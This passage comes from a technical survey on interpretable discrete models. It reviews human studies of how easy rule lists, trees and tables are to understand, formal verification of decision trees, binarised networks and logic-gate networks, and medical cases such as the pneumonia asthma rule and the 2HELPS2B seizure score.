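In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people with no experience of credit-scoring models to answer questions using such models, presented as decision tables, decision trees or written rules. (A decision table is a rule table that merges rows where an input makes no difference.) Participants answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables, which they also preferred. Larger models led to more wrong answers.

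Other formats work better for other questions. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a study in which written if-then-else rules beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. A table suits the opposite task, where the reader starts with a case and looks up the output. In a Slovenian experiment, reported in *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, trees did better than rule tables, three-dimensional graphs and lists of weights. How easy the trees were to understand varied only a little with subject matter and type of information. So there is no good evidence that one discrete format is best in general.

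The evidence against long ordered lists is more consistent. To use the fifth rule in an ordered list, a reader also has to check the first four, whereas each rule in an unordered set can be read by itself. *Visualizing Rule Sets* reports an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted unordered sets faster and more accurately than ordered lists. Tong Wang's *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a similar result. In it, 66 students who had passed a test on how rules work used five kinds of rule model, trained on credit card data, to predict two cases each. They were least accurate with the only ordered list, and Wang suspects that the "else if" was the cause. They were fastest with Wang's own method, taking less than half as long as with two older ones, but it also favours small models, so format was not the only difference. CORELS also produces ordered lists,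 but with only three rules, a reader has few earlier rules to check.

### How size affects reading

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of rule sets. They wrote the rules by hand and presented them as the findings of a machine-learning system that had studied aliens. The rules recommended meals in one version and medicines in the other. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

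The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Other experiments varied how often conditions were repeated, or introduced one, three or five new concepts, each a combination of inputs. In the three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked a given one, or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The table shows how much time each change added, counting only correct answers.

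| Change | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of in place | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Asking about a changed fact instead of for a recommendation | 13.7 | 21.0 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both versions, while length had a statistically significant effect in only one and repetition in neither. This is partly due to the design. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so each new one added a step of reasoning, but they could skip lines that did not apply, so an extra line mostly added text to scan.

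In this experiment, readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and its own line than when it was written out where it was needed. This is surprising, since reused parts make engineers' large circuits readable. But each named concept appeared only twice and was new to the reader. Named concepts may well save time for someone who has seen the same adder in a hundred circuits. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

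None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The largest rule sets had 10 lines with five output terms each, so the experiment did not reach a size at which readers failed. This may reflect who took part. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules would lead to slower answers rather than more errors. Huysmans and colleagues, by contrast, found more errors with larger models.

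The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of a right answer were about a quarter or a fifth as high for questions about a changed fact as for questions about a recommendation. Someone who got 95% of the recommendation questions right would get only about 80% of the changed-fact questions right. Going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds, less than switching to the harder question did. Yet a refused loan applicant or a worried doctor is likely to ask the harder question.

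These results give little support for any exact limit on length, including the limit of about 50 conditions in *TT-Sparse*. Looking up one case in a rule set takes roughly a second longer for each added line, at least up to 10 lines. Understanding what the whole model does is much harder because rules can overlap and interact, and Lage and colleagues did not test that task. A rule set with 200 conditions might therefore be too long for anyone to review as a whole but still usable for explaining single decisions.

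Participants' ratings of how easy the rules were to use mostly followed response time. Lage and colleagues warn that this may have little to do with understanding, because people who finish sooner on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour.

### Simulating a model and using it well

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants from Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. All of them saw the same apartments and, except for one unusual apartment, the same predictions. Differences in behaviour on the other apartments could therefore come only from how the model was presented.

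In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups with a model. In a repeat with 750 people and lower prices, the difference was about 1.0 standard deviations.

People who were better able to predict the model's output did not use the model better. On ordinary apartments, they would have done best to copy the model, because their own adjustments made the estimates worse on average. People who saw the two-feature model's weights departed from its predictions about as much as people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions departed from those. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. In the first experiment, people with the clear, small model reported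 a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely.

The experiments used two unusual apartments to test whether people could catch a model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused this error, corrected it less than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but those who saw the weights priced it less accurately.

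Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before seeing any model, and those with clear models then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A later look at the first two experiments fits this explanation. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at simulating the model, and their price estimates for ordinary apartments were the least accurate of any group with a model.

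All of these models were linear, which limits what the results show about discrete rules. A person has to multiply and add to simulate a linear model, but only has to look up the answer in a rule table. A short rule also shows the reader a few relevant conditions instead of eight numbers, so it may distract less. The mistake depended on a combination of bathrooms and bedrooms, which a decision tree can represent, unlike a sum of separate effects. The results apply more directly to models that add up weighted rules, such as TT-Sparse, because their readers face the same kind of arithmetic, often with more terms.

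### Teachers, estate workers and black boxes

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison in *It's Just Not That Simple* with people who worked in relevant fields. They asked 168 people in school education about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 people in real estate about models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest). Some saw the random forest with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down.

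Participants predicted a model's output for one student or house and picked the feature that mattered most to the model overall. As a group, the readable models did not differ significantly from the black boxes on either task, and participants found them more confusing. The tree did worst on the second task because many people mistakenly picked the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though they could see every rule and had received a description of which features were important.

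There are reasons to doubt that the black boxes were equally well understood. Everyone received a summary of which features mattered most, so even the plain random forest came with an explanation. Teachers can also guess which students are likely to fail without knowing anything about the model, a problem Lage and colleagues avoided by using aliens. Each participant did each task only once per model. With 160 answers per group in each field, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Bell and colleagues add that their question about the most important feature confused some people, who answered for the particular student or house instead of the model as a whole.

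They also measured accuracy, and the result depends on the measure. Schools and tax offices can often act on only some cases, so the study assumed they could tutor or inspect a quarter of the cases. "Top quarter" in the table is the percentage of cases in the model's highest-ranked 25% that actually belonged there.

| Model | Students, accuracy | Students, top quarter | Houses, accuracy | Houses, top quarter |
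|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression (Ridge or Lasso) | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

For students, logistic regression lost almost no accuracy. For houses, an office using XGBoost would choose correctly in 85 of 100 inspections, compared with 78 for the best readable model. But participants never saw XGBoost or logistic regression, the strongest models of each kind, so the study does not show that the most accurate black box was also easy to understand. The tree, the only model in the table with discrete rules a person could read, was the least accurate for both students and houses by the ordinary measure.

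Bell and colleagues acknowledge that nothing was at stake for their participants and that tasks like these may not reflect real decisions. More importantly, neither they nor Lage and colleagues asked anyone to find a fault in a model. Advocates of readable models often point to faults that only an expert would recognise, such as the pneumonia model's low risk for asthmatics. Asking laypeople to price apartments is a poor test of whether readability helps experts find such faults, and so is asking people to work with rules about aliens, a subject chosen so that no one has expertise.

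AI systems can also read rules, and far more of them than a person can. But in the study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, many of the language model's descriptions of single weights failed on new text, so an AI reader's account needs testing too.

### The price people accept

Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, asked people directly how much accuracy they would give up for a readable rule. Their method pairs a black box with a rule list whose most accurate rules come first. Whenever a rule matches a case, the user can accept its answer or ask the black box instead. One such list predicts juvenile delinquency from a survey:

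| Rule | Children covered | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 5% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 8% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 27% |

Using all four rules lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point overall, but nearly half of that loss comes from the fourth rule. Using only the first rule gives a readable reason for most children without lowering accuracy.

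In the survey, 154 people, mostly students of computer science or business, each made 12 choices between a rule and a black box after seeing the estimated accuracy of both. Pan and colleagues removed ten people who failed check questions. About 80% of the rest chose the rule at a relative loss in accuracy of up to 4%, such as a drop from 80% to 76.8%. Only about 60% chose it at a loss of 5%, but at least 30% still did at a loss of 25%, such as a drop from 80% to 60%.

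These are stated preferences, and the participants did not face the consequences of wrong predictions. The survey did not test whether they understood the rules or would have used them well. In the apartment experiments, people who were more confident in a clear model did not make better use of it, so people's preference for rules is weak evidence that the rules help them. People may still have good reasons to accept some loss, such as being able to challenge a decision.

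Taken at face value, a limit of 4% would allow some readable models and exclude others. In the study by Bell and colleagues, the decision tree was 3% less accurate than XGBoost for houses and 8% less accurate for students, while logistic regression lost only about 1% on both. The more accurate version of the rule circuit that Li and colleagues extracted from DistilGPT2 still lost 11%, more than most of the people surveyed would accept.

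## Checking discrete models by computer

A model's weights distracted people in the apartment experiments, but this problem does not affect software. Formal verification can prove that a model never makes a given kind of mistake, provided someone first defines the mistake precisely. For example, a lender might require that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal.

Suppose the lender uses this rule list:

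1. If income is below £20,000 and the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Else if the applicant has defaulted before, refuse.
3. Else if income is at least £20,000, approve.

The lender refuses everyone else. Income can take many values, but the list distinguishes only two ranges, so four comparisons cover every possible applicant:

| Guarantor | Past default | Income below £20,000 | Income of £20,000 or more |
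|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | approve | refuse |

The last row breaks the requirement, because someone with a guarantor and a past default can lose the loan by earning more. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but together they produce this fault.

With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there would be about 10³⁰ comparisons. A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, avoids listing them all. It takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. Let g mean "has a guarantor" and d mean "has defaulted before". The list approves low earners if g is true and high earners if d is false, so an applicant breaks the requirement if

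g AND NOT (NOT d)

The solver finds that this is true when g and d are both true, which is the last row of the table. Now suppose the lender deletes the income condition from the first rule. The list then also approves high earners who have a guarantor, and the formula becomes

g AND NOT (g OR NOT d)

This requires g to be both true and false, so no applicant can satisfy it. The solver has therefore proved that the new list meets the requirement. On a large formula, a solver tries a value and follows its consequences. If they contradict each other, it records the combination of values that caused the contradiction and never tries that combination again. One record can rule out a huge number of cases, although the worst case still takes exponential time.

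### Small changes to an input

Researchers most often compare models by their robustness to small changes. A model is robust on a photograph if no change of at most ε to each pixel's colour values alters its answer. With ε = 8/255, for example, each value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Verified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the model classifies correctly and on which software has proved it robust.

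For a single decision tree, it is easy to check whether a small change in the input can change the answer. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as "first reading above 0.6 and second above 0.35". A patient with readings of 0.5 and 0.3 is 0.1 and 0.05 away from those limits, so no change smaller than 0.1 can move the patient into that box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that software can find the nearest box with a different answer in time proportional to the size of the tree.

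Boosted trees are much harder to check, because one small change can move the input to a new leaf in many trees at once. Finding the worst combination of leaves is NP-complete. For a boosted model with 200 trees that classified MNIST digits, an exact method took about 10 minutes per image. Chen and colleagues' method gives a slightly cautious answer and took 12.6 seconds. It verified an accuracy of 78% for brightness changes of up to 0.2, where black is 0 and white is 1.

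That model came from a training method designed for robustness. For ordinary boosted trees on the same digits, a change of 0.011, or about 3 grey levels out of 255, was enough on average to alter the answer. The robust model required a change of 0.264. So discrete tests do not make a model robust, although they help software measure how fragile it is.

Training can also make checking easier. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) keeps the thresholds of different trees far enough apart that one small change to a feature cannot cross thresholds in two trees. Software can therefore analyse each tree separately and combine the results, which takes little longer than reading the trees once.

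### Binarised and truth-table networks

In a binarised network, every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is −1 or +1. Each neuron is therefore equivalent to a statement such as "at least 40 of these 70 conditions hold", which a SAT solver can handle. In practice, binarised networks often keep a few continuous parameters. The most accurate traffic-sign network in a 2026 verification competition had 1.77 million binary parameters and 2,368 real-valued ones, and it classified 96.5% of German signs correctly. A network with only binary parameters classified 81.5% correctly, though it also received smaller images.

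*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) introduced TTnet, which has continuous weights during training but limits each unit to at most 16 input bits. Each unit is a tiny neural network that outputs one bit. After training, software turns each unit into a truth table, as in *TT-Sparse*, but TTnet stacks its units in layers and slides them across an image. One example unit takes four bits and has 20 weights, including 10, −5 and 9. Trying all 16 possible inputs shows that it outputs 1 only when the fourth bit is on and the other three are off. The solver uses this rule instead of the weights.

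Wider tables make TTnet more accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 77.5% with four inputs per table to 86.0% with 16 and 89.1% with 24. But each added input doubles the number of rows to compute, and a table with 24 inputs has 16.8 million rows.

### Ordinary networks

Verifying an ordinary network of ReLU units exactly is also NP-complete. The leading tools start with a rough estimate and refine it. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and a network computes

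output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1)

The first unit gives a value between 0 and 1, and the second a value between 0 and 0.9. Subtracting the ranges puts the output between −0.9 and 1. This range is correct but much wider than necessary, because it ignores that both units depend on the same x. The tool therefore splits the problem at x = 0.1, where the second unit switches on. If x is at most 0.1, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x. If x is larger, the output is x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1. The two cases prove that the output lies between 0 and 0.1. A large network has many thousands of units to split on, so the method is practical only if the tool can prove most cases without splitting.

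Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of a competition between such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The test problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. Other problems are versions of the income requirement, such as whether a network that estimates the size of a database query's result always gives a larger estimate for a larger input. Transformers are still difficult to verify, and the two in the competition have only two or three layers and are about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10.

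Benamira and colleagues report that checking TTnet on one CIFAR-10 image took 0.14 seconds on average. On ordinary networks from an earlier competition, α,β-CROWN took 175 seconds per image and left 27% of the questions unanswered. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison, because the networks are different.

The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same values of ε. The figures for the two discrete networks come from Benamira and colleagues, and those for the ordinary networks come from Ladner and colleagues.

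| Network | ε | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Checking time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTnet | 2/255 | 49.2% | 32.3% | 0.06 s |
| Binarised | 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s |
| Ordinary | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | over 1,000 s for 6.6% of images |
| TTnet | 8/255 | 31.1% | 21.1% | 0.04 s |
| Binarised | 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | over 1,000 s for 1.3% of images |

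At both values of ε, the ordinary network's verified accuracy is higher than TTnet's accuracy on unchanged images. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice for someone who wants guarantees for as many photographs as possible and can accept longer checks. Proofs are much faster for the discrete networks, but those networks classify fewer images correctly to begin with. Part of the gap comes from training, since the ordinary networks were trained with a recent method that rewards provable robustness, while Benamira and colleagues leave such methods for future work. Their most accurate compact circuit for CIFAR-10 reaches 84.6%, but it takes 1.2 billion gates and starts with a layer of continuous weights, so it is not the network in the table.

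Discrete networks do much better on handwritten digits. On MNIST, TTnet's verified accuracy for changes of up to 0.1 was 95.1%, at 0.012 seconds per image, and the binarised network's was 91.7%. For changes of up to 0.3, the binarised network did better, with 77.6% compared with 66.2% for TTnet.

Some continuous networks need no separate verifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change. If the top class leads by 0.6 and that lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. This guarantee takes almost no computation, though it can understate how large a change the network tolerates. Designers can therefore make checking fast without discrete parameters by suitably restricting the continuous ones.

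### Fairness across all applicants

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved properties that hold for every possible input, whereas a robustness proof for one photograph does not cover other photographs. For fairness, they required that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, get the same answer whenever the network is confident enough about one of them. They measured confidence as the winning class's share of the output gates that are on.

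Gate networks are easy to translate for a SAT solver. Three conditions fully describe an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c: c is off or a is on, c is off or b is on, and c is on or at least one of a and b is off. Kresse and colleagues encode two copies of the network, one for each person, and check whether the copies can disagree while one is confident. They repeat the check with different confidence thresholds to find the lowest at which the network is provably fair.

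The tested networks had 150 to 900 gates and were trained on five datasets about income, credit, law school and reoffending. The solver completed every fairness check on one of the largest reoffending networks in under 10 seconds each. But with an eight-hour limit, it failed on nearly all the German credit networks with more than 300 gates. The number of output gates mattered more than the total number of gates, because the solver has to account for how many output gates are on. For the income data, adding output gates slowed verification considerably, while adding gates to earlier layers made little difference. But adding output gates also improved accuracy more. The largest network built this way reached 83.4%, compared with 82.6% when only the earlier layers grew.

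The convolutional gate network has 61 million gates, nearly 70,000 times as many as the largest of these networks. The results show that software can prove strong properties of small gate networks, but not that it can do so for gate networks that recognise photographs.

These models are hard to compare with ordinary networks. Kresse and colleagues cite an earlier study that checked ordinary networks on the same income and credit data. It found unfair pairs or ran out of time, but never proved a network fair. But it tested for fairness at every level of confidence, and perhaps none of its networks met that standard.

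A proof can also be correct but apply to none of the predictions a network can make. When Kresse and colleagues checked robustness on the income data and allowed larger differences between two people, the lowest safe confidence was one that no input could reach.

### Whether the checker is right

Verification tools can have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 of these answers, but the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding makes errors more likely for continuous networks, because many tools model the network with exact real numbers while it runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues had to standardize the software version and hardware used to judge counterexamples, because an input very close to a boundary can get different answers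 on different computers.

One remedy is to make the tool write out its proof so that a simpler program can check each step. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) do this for binarised networks in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, using a checker that they have proved correct. Their solver settled all 125 problems in which no harmful change existed, taking 16 seconds on average, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. While building the system, they found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had not revealed.

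The same benchmark had 960 questions, so in the other 835 cases, or 87%, at least one small set of bit flips changed the network's answer. Because almost every network fails somewhere, a verdict of "not robust" gives little information, so Yang and colleagues estimate how many harmful changes exist. Their method adds random parity conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining harmful changes, until few enough are left to list. If 50 remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. The estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The system produced fully checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for an older method that translated each neuron into many small clauses.

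Bits make a model easier to check because there is no rounding error to account for, and because solvers for Boolean formulas have long produced checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal for their competition. Tools for continuous networks are catching up, however. *TorchLean* (2026) expresses neural networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of its theorems covers the usual last step of a robustness proof, where the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score.

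### Explanations that are hard to compute

Readers of a model often want the reason for one decision rather than a guarantee about all of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Pablo Barceló and others, compares how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions about different models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

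| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | easy | harder than NP-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

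Every question is at least as hard to answer for multilayer networks as for linear models and trees, which supports the common view that multilayer networks are less interpretable. But the second question is easier to answer for linear models than for trees. Suppose a model approves a loan when 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and all four inputs are on. A program can add inputs from the largest weight down until the total is high enough. Here a alone gives 5, but a and b together give 8, so these two guarantee approval even if c and d are off.

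This shortcut does not work for a tree, because its inputs have no fixed weights. To guarantee an approval, the chosen inputs must contradict at least one condition on the path to every refusal leaf. One input may block leaves 1 and 4, while another may block leaves 2, 3 and 4. Finding the smallest set of inputs that blocks every refusal leaf is a well-known hard problem. Counting, however, is easier for a tree, because a program can add up the cases leaf by leaf. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach a total, which also becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers. These results describe how difficulty grows with size, so a question about a network with five units can still be easier than the same question about a tree with a million leaves.

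The path through a tree gives a reason for a decision, but often a longer one than necessary. In the tree for "at least two of a, b and c are on", one path has a on, b off and c on. Only a and c matter, since the output would also be 1 with b on. Four of the tree's six paths contain one irrelevant condition.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found irrelevant conditions throughout published trees and in trees from several learning programs. They also proved that for some functions every tree must have paths with arbitrarily many irrelevant conditions. For example, suppose a bank approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one of ten pairs, and its tree checks the pairs in order. An applicant who meets the first condition but not the second in nine pairs, and both in the tenth, follows a path with 20 conditions, but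 only the last two explain the approval. An applicant who read the whole path might think that failing nine conditions had helped.

Software can quickly remove these unnecessary conditions. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether the rest still contradict every path to the opposite answer. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) shows that this test takes polynomial time. None of the conditions left at the end can be dropped, although a different explanation might be shorter. So even a model that people can read in full may need a program to explain its decisions well.

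Logic alone cannot find every redundant condition. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, give the example of a rule for people who were born in the UK, did not go to university, are unmarried and were not born in the US. The last condition is redundant because nobody is born in two countries, but a program that represents the conditions only as four bits cannot detect this unless someone adds that fact.

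### Moving learned behaviour into provable code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious use of proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A neural network would first learn a useful skill. AI tools would then work out the algorithm inside the network, rewrite it as ordinary code, and write a proof that the code meets a stated requirement. Before a machine ran the code, a small trusted program would check the proof. Users would not have to understand the code or trust the AI that wrote it, because a wrong proof would fail the check.

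The proposal avoids the limits of human readers, but it depends on extracting the algorithm from the network. So far, this has worked for small tasks with exact solutions, such as those for which MIPS produced Python code. It has worked much less well for language, as the circuits of Li and colleagues showed.

A more basic objection is that the hard part is stating the property to be checked. The income requirement takes one line because income is a number, but nobody has a formula for "this photograph shows a pedestrian" or "this advice will not harm the person who follows it". Robustness proofs don't need such a formula because they only compare a model's answer on an image with its answers on similar images. But a model that gives every image the same label is also robust, just as a lender that refuses everyone meets the income requirement. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world,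 such as that a sensor works or that an applicant's recorded income is correct.

Even if nobody can define safety in general, it is useful to prove that a controller never exceeds a certain force, or that a program never reads memory it should not. Until recently, the amount of work needed to write proofs was a serious obstacle even for narrow requirements like these. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

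The effort this takes is now falling quickly. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

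This strengthens Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to have AI write the proofs. It also makes symbolic models more attractive, since AI could prove properties of a learned rule set or circuit that exists as code without years of expert work. Readability then matters less for the proof, which a program checks, and more for deciding what to prove.

But the 123 libraries already existed as code, and programmers know how to state the requirement "no memory errors". The project did not extract any algorithm from a neural network or make rules better at recognising photographs. If someone converted an image classifier into a circuit of a billion gates, Claude might prove that the circuit never crashes, but this would not show that it recognises pedestrians.

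Easier programming and proof-writing also help with continuous networks. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from its developers' instructions. It scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344 in the main part of the competition, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers from it.

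## Records of models used in medicine and aviation

Hospitals and aircraft designers have to choose which model to use, but few publish what they gave up by choosing it. Lipton cites a report in which the credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, but this does not show how much accuracy the company lost. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who helped build the models. An organisation that tried a readable model and dropped it has little reason to write about it, so the known cases are probably more favourable than average. They also rarely include a control group.

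### Pneumonia patients in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate models. The networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another.

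A rule learner trained on the same data was less accurate than the networks, but the team could read its rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death. This link existed only because asthmatics received intensive treatment, so the rule could not be used to decide who could safely go home. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that doctors suggested people with asthma also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

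The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still decided not to use the network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

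The model they chose therefore had continuous weights, and the discrete rules exposed a fault in the data. Later work suggests that correcting only that fault and going back to the black box would have been dangerous, because reading one model does not reveal everything that another has learned from the same data. When Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on one of the old datasets, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Caruana also mentions heart disease, and says that the rule learner had missed both that pattern and the one for chest pain.

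Like the EBM, the additive model is readable although its parameters are continuous. It has one curve for each of 46 inputs and terms for ten pairs of inputs. Caruana and colleagues tested it on 4,352 pneumonia patients. They also tested a second model on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
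|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Caruana describes the new pneumonia model as just as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, but on that dataset the networks had scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues give no additive-model result for the other dataset, where avoiding the network had lowered the score by 0.09.

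They also measured the effect of making the inputs discrete. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54, for methods that could not use exact numbers. When the additive model used these ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The logistic regression in the table used them too, so most of the additive model's lead of 0.014 seems to come from having the exact measurements.

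A doctor can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The doctor cannot check whether such a repair is right by measuring accuracy on past records, because asthma patients in those records died less often. Whether to change the term also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep it, since the insurer's patients will keep receiving intensive treatment.

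Checking a whole model for such faults becomes impractical as the model grows. The model for predicting returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues instead examined the terms behind its predictions for three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This method explains a single prediction well, but it could miss a dangerous term that matters only for other patients.

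### A seizure score that fits in its name

After a stroke or a head injury, a patient can have seizures that cause further brain damage without any outward sign. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect them. Continuous monitoring is expensive and needs specialists, so hospitals have to decide whom to monitor and for how long. Many now use a score called 2HELPS2B:

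| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Any of three high-risk patterns, such as repeated discharges on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of one of those three patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total determines the predicted risk of a seizure:

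risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

This gives about 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2 and 50% for 3. The score is a single neuron with small whole-number weights, and it is readable because it has only six. Each cut-off also corresponds to a short rule. For instance, a patient scores at least 2 if brief bursts or at least two of the other five findings are present.

People usually make such scores by training a logistic regression and rounding its weights, which can remove useful inputs or distort the predicted risks. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search over whole-number weights directly. Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, approximates the curved error function from below with planes, which take much less computation to evaluate. The planes give a lower limit on the error within any group of candidate scores, so the algorithm can use branch-and-bound search,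 as CORELS does, and prove that a score is the best for the training data.

The data for 2HELPS2B were 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 possible inputs per recording. The doctors wanted a score with at most six inputs, and it could not contradict medical knowledge by, for example, treating an earlier seizure as a good sign. They later asked for a version with only four inputs and further restrictions.

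| Model | Inputs used | Weights | AUC |
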